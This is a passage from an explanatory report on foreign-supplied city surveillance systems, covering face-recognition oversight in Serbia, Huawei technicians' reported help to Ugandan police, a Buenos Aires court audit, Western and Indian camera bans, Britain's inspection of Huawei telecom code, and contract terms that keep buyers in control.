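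The draft does not say that maintaining an AI system abroad needs a licence, but China has written such rules for other industries. For solar factories, the ministry's spokesperson said that companies must apply for a licence to install, adjust, improve or upgrade production lines abroad if the work involves listed technology. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 62 of 2025 went further for rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, by requiring a licence to export the technology for maintaining and repairing production lines as well as for building them. About a month later, China suspended that rule for a year as part of the same truce with the United States. A similar rule for camera networks would let Beijing stop repairs to a foreign city's system without asking the supplier to break a contract or tamper with the cameras.

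## Can the buying state inspect the system and turn it off?

A government whose servers are in its own building can stop a safe city system at any time by cutting the power. But the police would lose their ordinary cameras too, so the debate is usually about whether to switch off one function, most often face recognition. A parliament, court or regulator can forbid that function, but somebody has to examine the servers to confirm that it is off, and the people who can log in to them work for the police or the supplier.

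Since 2019, nobody outside the Serbian authorities has been able to prove whether the country's police use face recognition. The police have thousands of Huawei cameras that can support it, and no law expressly allows them to use it.

### Who can give the order, and who can check?

Powers differ from country to country, but they usually divide roughly like this:

| Body | What it can do | What limits its knowledge |
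|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry | Buy, change or scrap the system | It relies on police engineers and the supplier for technical facts |
| Police | Log in, change settings, unplug servers | Commanders may not know what each operator searches for |
| Data protection authority | Inspect, criticise plans, order the police to stop using data | It has few engineers and sees mainly what the police show it |
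| Courts | Suspend a system, annul a decision, reject evidence | They act only when somebody brings a case |
| Parliament | Pass or refuse laws and money, question ministers | The government's majority decides what to ask for |

To verify a ban on face recognition, an inspector has to find every server that receives video, list the programs on it and look for a database of face templates. Ordinary video storage doesn't need templates, so a recent set of them is strong evidence that somebody has run recognition software. Finding none is weaker evidence that the ban is being followed, because an administrator can delete the database or move it to another machine before the visit.

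Each visit also covers only one day. If the police use the software on five days a year, say for the largest demonstrations, an inspector who visits on 12 random days that year has about a 15% chance of arriving on one of those five. A log of every search would cover the days in between, provided the police can't edit it.

Searches of recorded video are harder still to detect. If the police took one frame per second from an hour of footage shot by a camera above a march, and each frame contained 30 faces, they would have 108,000 faces to search. A computer that needs a tenth of a second for each would finish in three hours. The police could do this in an ordinary office with a copy of the footage, and an inspection of the command centre would find no trace of it.

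### Belgrade bought the cameras first

In 2014 a driver killed a young man on a Belgrade bridge and fled to China. Serbian police sent photographs of the driver to their Chinese colleagues, who arrested him three days later, according to RFE/RL. The speed impressed Serbian officials. In 2017 the interior ministry signed a strategic partnership agreement with Huawei, and in 2019 the Serbian government made a smart-city agreement with the company. The contract for several thousand cameras dates from 2020, according to Bezbedan Balkan, a regional security website.

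In early 2019, the interior minister and the police director first announced the plan to put 1,000 cameras with face recognition at 800 places in Belgrade. By January 2022 the plan had grown to 8,100 cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition vendor Huawei digs deeper into strategic Serbia*.

SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, asked the ministry for the contracts and the camera locations. In *Living under the watchful eye*, it reports that the ministry called everything about the purchase confidential. The police director had said on television that the police chose the sites after a broad analysis of crime in the city. When SHARE Foundation asked for that analysis, the ministry replied that no document contained the analysis or the locations. It is hard to believe that the police had no written record of the 800 sites they chose.

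Huawei disclosed more about the system than its Serbian customer did. Its case study, which SHARE Foundation found on the company's website, described a trial with nine cameras at five places, including the ministry's headquarters and a sports arena. The first phase then included 100 cameras at more than 60 places and a rebuilt command centre. The page disappeared soon after SHARE Foundation wrote about it, but the group had saved a copy. Andrej Petrovski, its director of technology, told RFE/RL that the removal meant the subject was a serious political concern for the Serbian government. That is a reasonable guess, though Huawei may have had its own reasons.

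When the minister announced the cameras, Serbia had no Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection, the official best placed to ask questions about them. The Commissioner is independent of the government and can inspect ministries, but the last one's term had ended in December 2018 and parliament had not yet elected a successor. A new data protection law was to apply only from 21 August 2019. It had no section on video surveillance because the justice ministry had argued for a separate law, which nobody had drafted.

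### Two failed impact assessments

Under the new law, a public body that plans a high-risk use of personal data must first carry out an impact assessment of how the system will affect people's rights. It must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary, list the risks and say how it will reduce them. The Commissioner reviews the assessment. When SHARE Foundation asked for the ministry's assessment before August 2019, the ministry answered that the law did not apply yet.

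The ministry did eventually submit an assessment. SHARE Foundation examined it with two other organisations, and Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Serbia’s MoI Should Suspend the Introduction of Smart Video Surveillance Systems* lists the problems they found. The ministry had not fully described how it would use the data, and it had not assessed the risks to citizens or said how it would address them. It had also overstated the effect on crime by choosing favourable studies. The Commissioner published an opinion that the assessment did not meet the law's requirements, according to SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*.

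A second assessment also failed. Milan Marinović, who became Commissioner in 2019, told RFE/RL that neither assessment contained enough safeguards to ensure that the police could access only the records of wanted or missing people.

His objection was about which photographs the software could search. The interior ministry holds one collection of suspects and missing people, and a much larger one of ordinary citizens, taken from identity cards and passports. If the police could search the larger collection, they could identify almost any adult on the street, but they would also make far more mistakes. At one false match per ten million comparisons, checking each passer-by against five million identity photographs would produce about one false match for every two people. To use the larger collection, the police would have to raise the threshold for a match sharply or have officers sort through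 lists of similar faces.

The Commissioner's opinions denied the ministry the approval it wanted and gave its critics an official document to cite, but they did not stop the installation. Danilo Krivokapić of SHARE Foundation later cited police figures of more than 1,000 cameras at 600 locations, according to SEE Check's *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights*. A camera that only records needs less legal justification than one that recognises faces, so the ministry could keep installing equipment for a function it was not allowed to use.

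The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), a group of journalists, searched Serbian procurement records in a 2024 project. It found that smaller buyers, including schools, kindergartens, markets and public companies, had bought equipment that can recognise faces, often without any assessment, according to Vreme, a Belgrade weekly. BIRN and several local newsrooms later found that in Novi Sad the cameras on 200 city buses send their recordings to software that can store up to a million personal profiles, according to NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association. The Commissioner may learn of a purchase from the newspapers, and he can reject an assessment only if the buyer submits one.

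### A ban made of missing permissions

The interior ministry also tried to get parliament's permission for biometric surveillance, including live face recognition in public places, by adding it to a draft police law in 2021. SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* describes a three-week public debate in which European digital-rights groups and a French member of the European Parliament joined the Serbian critics. The interior minister withdrew the draft that September.

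The ministry published a second draft in December 2022. According to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*, the system would have detected every face in the recorded footage, extracted biometric data from it and kept the pictures for 72 hours, all without a court order. An automated search would have looked for particular people in real time. A semi-automated search would have used stored data to identify someone or trace where a known person had been, so the police could have chosen whom to look for after the footage was recorded. The government withdrew this draft on 26 December, according to SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*.

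The third version appeared in April 2026. By then Serbia had promised the European Union a new police law in return for money from an EU fund, and the grace period for adopting it was due to end in June. The ministry split the proposal into a law on internal affairs and one on police data. Pejić Nikić (2026), in her *Komentar na Nacrt zakona o obradi podataka o ličnosti* for the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, welcomed the removal of the most disputed provisions on biometric surveillance but found weaknesses that would affect any camera system. Some articles set a minimum time for the police to keep data where they should have set a maximum. Only one article dealt with safeguards, and it merely named them and left the details to the minister.

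The accompanying draft on internal affairs would have reduced parliament's oversight mainly to considering reports, according to the National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026), from a forum of Serbian civil-society groups. The police law then in force let members of parliament oversee police spending and the use of certain powers. Transparency Serbia, an anti-corruption organisation, proposed that the ministry report its secret purchases to the relevant committee every year. The ministry refused, saying the committee could always ask for more information. But the government's majority on the committee would have to vote for such a request.

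Removing face recognition from a draft does not forbid it. An article in a 2018 law on police records already lets the ministry keep biometric data from video and sound recordings. Pisarić (2026), in *Personal Data Processing by the Police in Serbia*, points out that the law does not specify which types, and concludes that the article conflicts with the general data protection law. Parliament should have reconciled the two laws by the end of 2020 but did not. The Commissioner treats the lack of clear permission as a prohibition, and he is probably right. But a ministry lawyer could cite the 2018 article, and no Serbian statute expressly bans the police from using face recognition.

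Politics then overtook the reform. Parliament adopted a new weapons law that had gone through public debate alongside the police drafts (session reported in B92, *Završeno Osmo vanredno zasedanje Skupštine Srbije; Usvojeno svih 18 tačaka*, 2026). Glavonjić's *Da li najavljeni zakon može da 'očisti' policiju Srbije od kriminala?* reports that the government announced another law, on criminal officers, after investigators arrested the head of Belgrade's police on suspicion of covering up a murder. By the autumn President Aleksandar Vučić had resigned, an election campaign had begun and a caretaker minister was running the police. Neither the 2018 laws nor the April drafts expressly allow live face recognition.

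### Is the recognition software running?

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade* reports that a Serbian assistant minister told a parliamentary hearing in May 2021 that face recognition was not in use. That could be true even if the police had the software. But Global Voices reports that the government usually answered enquiries by saying it had not acquired the software at all and used the cameras for ordinary video surveillance.

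The best test of these claims came after large environmental protests in late 2021. Photographs showed men in plain clothes filming the crowd with a Huawei device, and the authorities later fined more than 1,000 people for blocking roads and other traffic offences. Some people who were fined by post said no officer had checked their papers. Marinović inspected the interior ministry and found that it had not used face recognition.

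His finding depended partly on the ministry's own account. The ministry said in writing that it had no face-recognition capability and that the device, a police radio with a camera, could not recognize faces. The ministry owned similar devices but could not say whether the men in the photographs were its employees. Charles Rollet of IPVM told RFE/RL that someone could easily run pictures from such a device through recognition software afterwards.

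Courts learned more because people who contested their fines forced police officers to testify. RFE/RL read court records, and the legal organisation Civic Initiatives analysed 254 cases. Officers said they were ordered to film the protesters and identify them later. In one police station, superiors played the footage on a screen and asked officers to point out anyone they knew. Some officers testified that they had quotas, and others had searched social media. In several cases, judges dismissed the fines because the police could not prove they had told people about the filming. A researcher at Civic Initiatives called the method "low-tech facial recognition". RFE/RL found no use of recognition software, which small-town officers don't need to identify neighbours they know.

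Meanwhile the ministry was looking beyond Huawei for recognition software, and in 2021 it sought a program from the Swedish company Griffeye that searches photographs and video for faces. Marinović said that using it would break the law, and the ministry had not bought it by April 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan*. In October 2022 the talks reportedly concerned running the program on faces captured by the Huawei cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia lobbying Western support to carry on with smart city biometrics project*. BIRN later reported that the ministry had bought it. If the ministry used the program on Huawei footage, it could truthfully say that Huawei's recognition function was off while another company's software searched the same pictures.

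In June 2026, an anonymous source in the ministry made a stronger allegation, that the ministry had bought and installed two more programs, FindFace from the Russian company NtechLab and NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC, and that both were operational. *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026), from the Kosovo news site The Geopost, reports that neither the ministry nor the makers responded to requests for comment.

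Other evidence also suggests that the purchases took place. The ministry's 2019 procurement plan included an NEC face-recognition system, though no tender ever appeared. That year the non-profit group Qurium found a FindFace server at a Serbian hosting company, and in 2020 a co-founder of NtechLab told Forbes that the company had clients in Serbia. This evidence doesn't show who used the software. The hosting company also hosted NoviSpy, spyware that reports link to Serbia's intelligence agency, the BIA. If the BIA was the FindFace customer, an inspection of the interior ministry would have missed the system. The claim that the programs are running rests on one unnamed source.

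Outsiders have been much better at finding equipment than at learning how it is used. SHARE Foundation asked people to photograph cameras and upload the coordinates, and had mapped about 2,000 by 2022. Procurement records led outsiders to the school and bus systems. RFE/RL found that 42 local governments had bought surveillance cameras, some able to recognise faces, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*. Photographs can identify a camera's model and purchase orders can show what the buyer paid for, but neither can show whether an operator has started a program.

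The question became more urgent after a concrete canopy at Novi Sad's railway station collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people. Hundreds of thousands joined the protests that followed. In July and August 2025 the police detained or charged more than 1,600 people, most of them for minor public-order and traffic offences, according to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2026). Police thus had a strong reason to identify people in their footage, but no published case proves that they used software to do so. In autumn 2026 the caretaker interior minister attended a demonstration of drones for recording traffic offences, according to the Serbian government's website. Police had fined protesters for such offences in 2021.

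There is far better evidence that the Serbian authorities used spyware than that they used face recognition. SHARE Foundation confirmed that somebody had targeted at least 14 people in Serbia with spyware in 2026, including students and opposition politicians. A laboratory can find traces of spyware on a victim's phone, but the traces of face recognition are on the police's servers, so the person it identifies has nothing to hand over. A defendant may learn that the police used it only if an officer has to explain in court how he knew a name, and that safeguard depends on how good the courts are. The European Commission (2026) found that political pressure on Serbia's judges and prosecutors had increased significantly.

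### Kampala's helpful technicians

In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that technicians from Huawei, the supplier, had helped Ugandan police spy on Bobi Wine, a singer and member of parliament who was becoming President Yoweri Museveni's main rival. In 2018 a surveillance unit at police headquarters in Kampala had spent days trying to read his encrypted messages with Israeli-made spyware, and then asked Huawei staff who worked in the building for help. Within two days, according to the newspaper, the technicians had got into a WhatsApp group that Wine used to organise. The authorities stopped his planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters.

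The newspaper relied on security officials and on internal police documents that named the engineers. Huawei rejected the report and said its own investigation had cleared its employees. The newspaper found no evidence that Huawei's managers in China knew of the work or that the Chinese government was involved. Officials with inside knowledge are better witnesses than rivals or commentators, but no court or independent engineer has tested their account.

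The operation involved phones, but the same police force was buying a Huawei camera network for $126 million. In November 2020 security forces killed dozens of people during protests over another arrest of Wine, and the police said they were using the cameras to trace participants.

If the report is right, the Ugandan officers gave the instructions and Huawei's technicians carried them out. The unit had the spyware but didn't know how to make it work, and the technicians removed that practical limit. They had little effect on the legal limits, which were already weak. Ugandan law had required a judge's warrant for interception since 2010, but a judge can't refuse a warrant that officers never request. The country had no data protection law until 2019, so in 2018 there was no authority to which Huawei's staff or a worried officer could have reported the matter.

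### How a court checked in Buenos Aires

In Buenos Aires, by contrast, a court stopped a face recognition system and also found out what it had been doing. In April 2019 the city began running live face recognition on about 300 cameras, many in underground stations. The software was meant to search only for the roughly 40,000 people on a national register of fugitives. A local company, Danaide, supplied it, and press reports traced the recognition technology to NtechLab, whose co-founder also listed Argentina among its markets.

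That July the police held Guillermo Ibarrola for nearly a week because someone had put his identity number on the fugitive register in place of another man's. A digital-rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, sued the city over the system. The city said it had switched off face recognition when the pandemic began in 2020.

The judge, Roberto Gallardo, checked the city's account independently. To build a watchlist, the city had to request each person's photograph from the national identity register, which belonged to a different government and kept its own record of requests. That record showed about 9.9 million queries on some seven million people, including politicians and journalists, more than a list of 40,000 fugitives could account for. City officials said the police also had other lawful reasons to consult the register, which may explain some of the queries.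 Court-appointed experts examined the system itself and found more than 15,000 people in it who were not on the fugitive register.

Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022. The city had him removed from the case for alleged bias, but in September a second judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had unlawfully put the system into operation without the oversight its own rules required, including a special committee of the city legislature. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2023 and allowed the city to restart the system once it had created those safeguards.

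The judges had two advantages that Serbia's Commissioner lacked. The city needed data from the identity register, which kept its own log outside the city's control. The national government was also run by the city government's political opponents, so the register had no reason to protect the city by withholding that log.

### Does foreign supply make oversight harder?

Serbia offers a rough test of whether secrecy depends on the supplier, because its authorities have used products from several countries and have been secretive throughout. They treated the Huawei contract as secret and never published a tender for the Japanese software in their 2019 plan. The National Convention on the European Union cites a secret purchase of police vehicles in 2017, so the habit did not begin with face recognition. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* documents the authorities' use of NoviSpy, which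 was produced in Serbia, against activists.

Foreign companies were sometimes a better source of information than the ministry. The public learned the details of the first cameras from Huawei's advertising, and learned that FindFace was in Serbia partly from an interview with an NtechLab founder. Companies that sell abroad want to publicize their customers, a motive that a domestic maker working only for the intelligence agency doesn't have.

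Foreign supply does make inspection harder in some ways. A Serbian or Ugandan judge can summon a police officer but cannot compel an engineer who has returned to Shenzhen to appear. Examining the software's internal workings requires the supplier's help. An agreement between governments can also make a purchase look like diplomacy, and a government may be reluctant to let its regulator embarrass an important partner. Global Voices notes that Serbia and China had been cooperating on economic and technical matters since 2009, years before the ministry's partnership with Huawei.

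Despite these obstacles, the Serbian ministry could have published its camera locations or let independent experts examine its servers. A foreign supplier did not stop the court in Buenos Aires either, because the decisive evidence was in the state's own records. In Ecuador, too, the state itself gave its intelligence agency the video. Foreign supply mainly limits what an inspector can learn about the software, whereas official secrecy can prevent the inspection altogether.

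Marinović's office could try the Argentine method on the database of identity card and passport photographs that worried him. If the police checked faces against it one at a time, its log would show a surge of queries after each large protest. If they had copied the whole database to a FindFace or NeoFace server, the log would show few queries and one very large export. Either pattern would be easier to find than the recognition software itself, as long as the ministry that runs the register had not edited the log.

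## What have governments done to take control back, and has it worked?

Governments that distrust a foreign supplier have tried four remedies: removing its equipment, testing cameras before they go on sale, inspecting the supplier's source code, and writing contracts that keep control with the buyer. Each has had some success, but most of the evidence comes from office buildings, the camera market and telephone networks. That evidence applies only partly to a safe city system, which costs more to replace and has more points of control.

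| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the equipment | Ends the supplier's access at that site | New equipment and the labour to install it | Sites outside the order, and flaws in the replacement |
| Testing before sale | Keeps models with known weaknesses off the market | Laboratories, delays and fewer models to choose from | Cameras already on the wall, and later updates |
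| Inspecting source code | Finds flaws and poor engineering | Dozens of vetted specialists for many years | Whether the installed program matches the code |
| Contract and design terms | Lets the buyer see, move and stop its own system | Staff who can use the rights | Orders from the supplier's home state |

### Britain, Australia and Canada remove Chinese cameras

In November 2022 the British government told its departments to stop installing surveillance equipment made by companies subject to China's National Intelligence Law at sensitive sites. The wording covers Hikvision and Dahua without naming them. According to *British government bans Chinese surveillance cameras from sensitive locations*, an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record, the government also advised departments never to connect such equipment to their core networks and to consider removing it from less sensitive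 sites. In June 2023 it promised a timetable for removing equipment already installed.

Most of Britain's sensitive sites had never had Chinese-made surveillance equipment, according to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament. By April 2024, about half of those that did had replaced it, and the government expected the rest to finish by April 2025. On 18 November 2025, the security minister announced in *China-manufactured Surveillance Equipment* (Jarvis, 2025) that every sensitive site "originally identified" had finished. His statement gave no completion date, number of cameras or cost. In Westminster Brief's *China Espionage*, a minister makes the broader claim that removal was complete at all sensitive sites in Britain and abroad. The government told a member of parliament that it withholds the makes and models of its security systems on national security grounds (Parallel Parliament,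 *Question to the Cabinet Office*), so outsiders can't check either claim.

The UK order left out most of the cameras that watch the public. In 2022 the privacy group Big Brother Watch found Hikvision or Dahua cameras at 73% of local councils and 35% of police forces, according to a&s Adria's *UK government ban for Chinese Hikvision CCTV cameras*. A minister told Alton that the new Procurement Act did not oblige police forces to remove theirs (*Government admits that while they are removing Hikvision cameras on security grounds*, 2023). In June 2026 Jarvis still said that each force decides what to buy when asked about Chinese technology in policing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

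Britain's surveillance camera commissioner had pointed out the inconsistency within weeks of the order, in a blog post called *Digital asbestos* (2022). He asked whether drones unfit to fly over sensitive government sites were fit for sensitive police work. Ministers could answer that a street camera sees only what any passer-by sees, while a camera in a ministry records who meets whom. But if the reports from Tehran are right, even a camera overlooking parked cars helped an enemy learn the routines of a government's bodyguards.

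Before opposition senator James Paterson asked for an audit, Australia's Department of Home Affairs could not say how many Chinese-made surveillance devices were in government buildings, Gizmodo Australia reported. The audit found at least 913 devices in 254 buildings, according to SBS's *The government is being urged to rip out Chinese 'spy cameras'*. Almost every department had some, and the defence minister promised to remove any found in his department, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2023).

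There is little public data on Australia's progress. According to SBS's *Removal of Chinese-made surveillance systems from MPs offices underway*, officials told a Senate committee in February 2023 that 65 members of parliament had Hikvision or Dahua cameras in their local offices, and that 45 of these offices were still waiting to have them removed. Their department had told politicians about the programme the previous July. Removal was slow even in small offices with a few cameras each.

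Canada went further on 27 June 2025, when it ordered Hikvision Canada to wind up and cease all operations, according to the Government of Canada's *National security decisions*. The company had 120 days to cancel its sales orders, stop after-sales support and dismiss its staff, and the government said it would forbid federal departments to buy or use Hikvision products (Norton Rose Fulbright's *Hikvision challenges government's national security order*). Hikvision challenged the order and asked the Federal Court to suspend it in the meantime. The court refused in September 2025, but the challenge could continue, according to Canadian Lawyer.

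The Canadian order ends local support for Hikvision cameras but does not require cities, police forces or shops to remove them. A city that keeps its cameras is therefore somewhat worse off. The order does not cover Hikvision's affiliates abroad, as Biometric Update's *Canada directs Hikvision to stop local operations* notes, so owners can probably still download firmware from the parent company.

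American restrictions also applied mainly to sales. A 2022 ban covered new models from several Chinese makers, and in June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended it to imports of more of their equipment, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reports that Hikvision confirmed in December 2026 that it would stop supplying cameras to the American market.

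A replacement camera may contain parts from the maker the buyer wanted to avoid. Until October 2026, American rules allowed an otherwise lawful device to contain a chip from a banned company. The first devices the FCC blocked under the new rules were a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary that sells to surveillance companies (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). A city that replaced its Chinese cameras before the rules changed could have bought another brand's cameras with a banned company's chips inside.

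Governments can afford to remove cameras when there are few of them. If replacing each device costs $1,500 including labour, Australia's 913 devices would cost about $1.4 million to replace, and a city's 8,000 cameras would cost $12 million. The city would also need new software, servers and training, and its new supplier would have its own signing key, maintenance staff and home government.

### India tests cameras before they reach the shops

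India regulates which cameras companies may sell. In 2021 a junior minister told parliament that about a million cameras in government institutions came from Chinese companies and that some sent video to servers abroad. In April 2024 the electronics ministry issued security standards, the Essential Requirements, for cameras that government bodies buy. The government then extended them to every camera sold in India and moved the deadline from October 2024 to 9 April 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *CCTV firms brace for disruption as India tightens regulations*.

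To get a certificate, a maker must state which country its main chip comes from and send the camera to an accredited laboratory, which looks for weaknesses such as unauthorised remote access, according to The Pioneer's *CCTV norms tightened, Chinese companies hit*. The laboratory checks whether the camera resists tampering, encrypts its communications and protects its firmware from alteration, and sometimes simulates attacks and tries to get in through hardware ports, Electronics For You reports. Makers must also give the laboratories source code.

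Many companies objected, including non-Chinese ones. Reuters reported in May 2025 that 17 Indian and foreign makers, including Bosch, Honeywell, Motorola Solutions and South Korea's Hanwha, had met officials that April and asked for more time. They complained about factory inspections, a shortage of laboratories, and the demand for source code, which many companies treat as their most valuable secret. Officials refused. Of the 342 applications in the system by late May, laboratories had finished testing 35, only one of them from a foreign company.

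The companies had a fair point about capacity, because a rule that nobody can comply with in time works as a ban. Their worry about source code also matters for security, because a laboratory that finds a flaw knows about it before the camera's owners do. The Indian government would then have the same sort of advance knowledge that China's reporting rules give Beijing.

The strictest effect came a year later, on 1 April 2026, when a two-year transition ended. From that date, Hikvision, Dahua and the Chinese-founded company TP-Link could no longer sell internet-connected cameras in India, according to Free Press Journal's *India's New CCTV Component Norms May End Chinese Presence From Market* (2026). Abhishek's *Hikvision and Dahua to Face Market Ban in India* says officials were reportedly refusing to certify any camera with a Chinese chip. The Daily Brief, an Indian broker's newsletter,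 says the rule bars chips and firmware from any country that shares a land border with India, and that Chinese cameras have vanished from the market.

Laboratory tests can catch a weak password system in a Taiwanese or Indian camera. The origin rule, which concerns chips, excludes a Chinese camera however well it tests, while a camera with another country's chip must still pass. The origin rule better addresses the worry that a home state could order its companies to misuse an update, since a camera that passes in April may receive new firmware in June. But a buyer who wants good security regardless of nationality gets more from the tests.

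Indian brands gained the most. Abhishek lists CP Plus, Qubo, Prama, Matrix and Sparsh as companies that had already switched to Taiwanese suppliers. Two of them grew partly by selling the products that India has now shut out. CP Plus's parent company distributed Dahua's cameras, and Prama ran a joint venture with Hikvision. These companies know the Indian market, and their engineers know the Chinese designs. Whether their new cameras are more secure depends on how much of the old software they kept, and buyers can't learn that from a certificate.

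India's rules have two other gaps. First, they govern only sales, so the million older cameras in government institutions can stay in place. Surat's 2026 maintenance tender provides for three more years of work on a network of Hikvision cameras, though the contractor may have to replace broken ones with certified models from other makers. Second, testing cameras doesn't stop people from misusing them, including those made in India. *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 investigators alleged that Pakistan's intelligence service had used cheap Chinese solar-powered cameras with their own 4G connections to spy in northern India, including on a railway line.

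### Britain reads Huawei's code

Britain made the best-documented attempt to control a foreign supplier's software by inspecting it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. It examined equipment that Huawei sold to British telephone companies, not cameras or police software. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff, 38 of them by the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of what is now the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

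A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the long string of machine instructions that the equipment runs. The inspectors could learn nothing certain about the equipment from reading source code unless its binary came from that code. A dishonest supplier could hand over a clean version and install another, and an honest but disorganised one could send the wrong files.

The solution is for the inspector to compile the source code with the supplier's tools and compare the result with the binary in the equipment. If they match, or if the inspector can explain every difference, the binary came from that source code. Engineers call this a repeatable build. It is harder than it sounds because compilers often write the date, folder names or other details of the computer into their output, so two compilations of the same code may differ even when nobody has tampered with it.

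In 2017 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Britain discovered that Huawei's headquarters was sending it only part of the code for each product. Huawei then sent everything again, and every new package contained more code than the old one, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). So for about seven years, the inspectors had been reading incomplete material at least some of the time. The centre and Huawei next tried to make repeatable builds of four products and succeeded with one. The board lowered its verdict, saying it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control.

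The following year went worse. One product had a repeatable build, but no telephone company could use that version because it depended on other software that did not fit the British networks. The centre had not finished checking the other three. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), nobody could be confident that the code the inspectors had read was the code running in Britain.

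In 2018 the inspectors evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the telephone companies. One version of Huawei's software for 4G base stations contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common open-source program for encrypting connections, drawn from four different releases. Fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have meant finding and repairing every copy. Huawei cut the number of copies to six in a later version of the software, but that version still contained ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

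They also found about 600 places in the base station's binary where the program copied data without checking that it would fit, a mistake that can let an intruder take over a machine. Huawei's rules required programmers to use a safer command, but some had defined a command with a safe-sounding name that ran the unsafe one, so a reviewer skimming the code would have seen nothing wrong. The board thought developers might in some cases have been hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

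The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, but that judgment covered only the flaws that the inspectors had found. They could not rule out a hidden function in a binary that they were unable to match to any code. The report therefore did not confirm that Huawei's technology was free of backdoors, although Guo Ping, the company's chairman at the time, said that it did (Huawei (2019)). The best reading of the evidence is that the engineering was poor enough to leave an intruder plenty of accidental ways in.

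Continued pressure brought results. During 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds that the inspectors could match to the source code, repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre reported, and promised matching builds for all telephone-network products sold in Britain from that December. By the start of 2021 Huawei and the telephone companies had also dealt with all but a quarter of the circuit boards that relied on an operating system nearing the end of its support. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

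That report also shows how much the centre depended on others. The hardware it requested arrived late in six of nine cases. A contract dispute limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. American sanctions on Huawei reduced the centre's output until Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company not on the sanctions list. In July 2020, after the United States tightened those sanctions, Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027, partly because the NCSC feared that it could no longer assess some of the products properly. The tighter sanctions did more to end the arrangement than the inspectors' findings did.

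The public also stopped receiving reports on the work. The government shelved the next report, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, and no later one has appeared.

The lesson for governments buying safe city systems is to demand repeatable builds before signing, since a supplier that has never built software this way may need years to start. The board warned that Huawei's practices varied between product groups, so the board's findings can't show that Huawei's cameras are equally bad. Face recognition would also be harder to inspect, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on millions of trained numbers that no reviewer can read like source code. An inspector can confirm that the police are running the same model file as last month, but has to test the model on faces to learn what it does.

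### Terms that a buyer can write into the contract

The fourth remedy costs least if a government applies it before it buys. A buyer that wants to keep all four powers over its system (to read the data, change the software, keep it working and stop it) would need terms like these:

- Servers stand in a building that the buyer controls, and the supplier has no standing connection. Engineers who need access ask for it, get an account that expires the same day, and work while someone from the buyer's side watches.
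- The system copies every login, search and download to a separate log that the supplier and the police operators can't edit. A court or auditor keeps it, as the identity register kept its own log in Buenos Aires.
- The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, an arrangement called escrow. The buyer receives the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintenance.
- Cameras and software follow open standards such as ONVIF, so that the buyer can replace one part at a time.
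- The buyer can export its video, logs and original watchlist photographs in formats that another company's software can open.
- The buyer rehearses a shutdown every year. It cuts the outside connection for a day, switches off face recognition while ordinary recording continues, and restores the system from a backup on empty servers.

Contract terms on code escrow and data export are only useful if somebody tests them. Escrowed code is worthless if it doesn't produce the program the city runs, and the Banbury inspectors needed years to discover how far Huawei was from meeting that standard. A yearly test build by the escrow company would reveal a mismatch while the supplier was still under contract. Data exports fail in similar ways, and the cheapest check is to ask a rival company to open a sample of the files.

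No published safe city contract is known to contain all six terms, but buyers have obtained some of them. Ecuador got the source code for its system, Malta planned to operate its system without Huawei, and Surat separated maintenance from supply. In Oslo, Ruter is adding a delay so that its staff can check signals before they reach its buses.

European cloud customers have gained the most. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has let them leave a provider with at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if meeting the 30-day deadline is technically impossible. Moving a month of video from a system as large as Lahore's would need the longer period. In April 2025, Microsoft promised in its contracts with European governments to contest any order to halt its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep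 back-up copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if needed.

Microsoft might lose such a case in court, and a contract cannot overrule the law of the supplier's home state. Adobe's customers in Venezuela also had contracts. It is therefore safer to use a system that works without its supplier than to rely on a promise that the supplier will stay. *Security update surveillance equipment*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), directs owners outside government to guidance on choosing a supplier and on the standards to demand when buying.

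### Are the bans trade policy in disguise?

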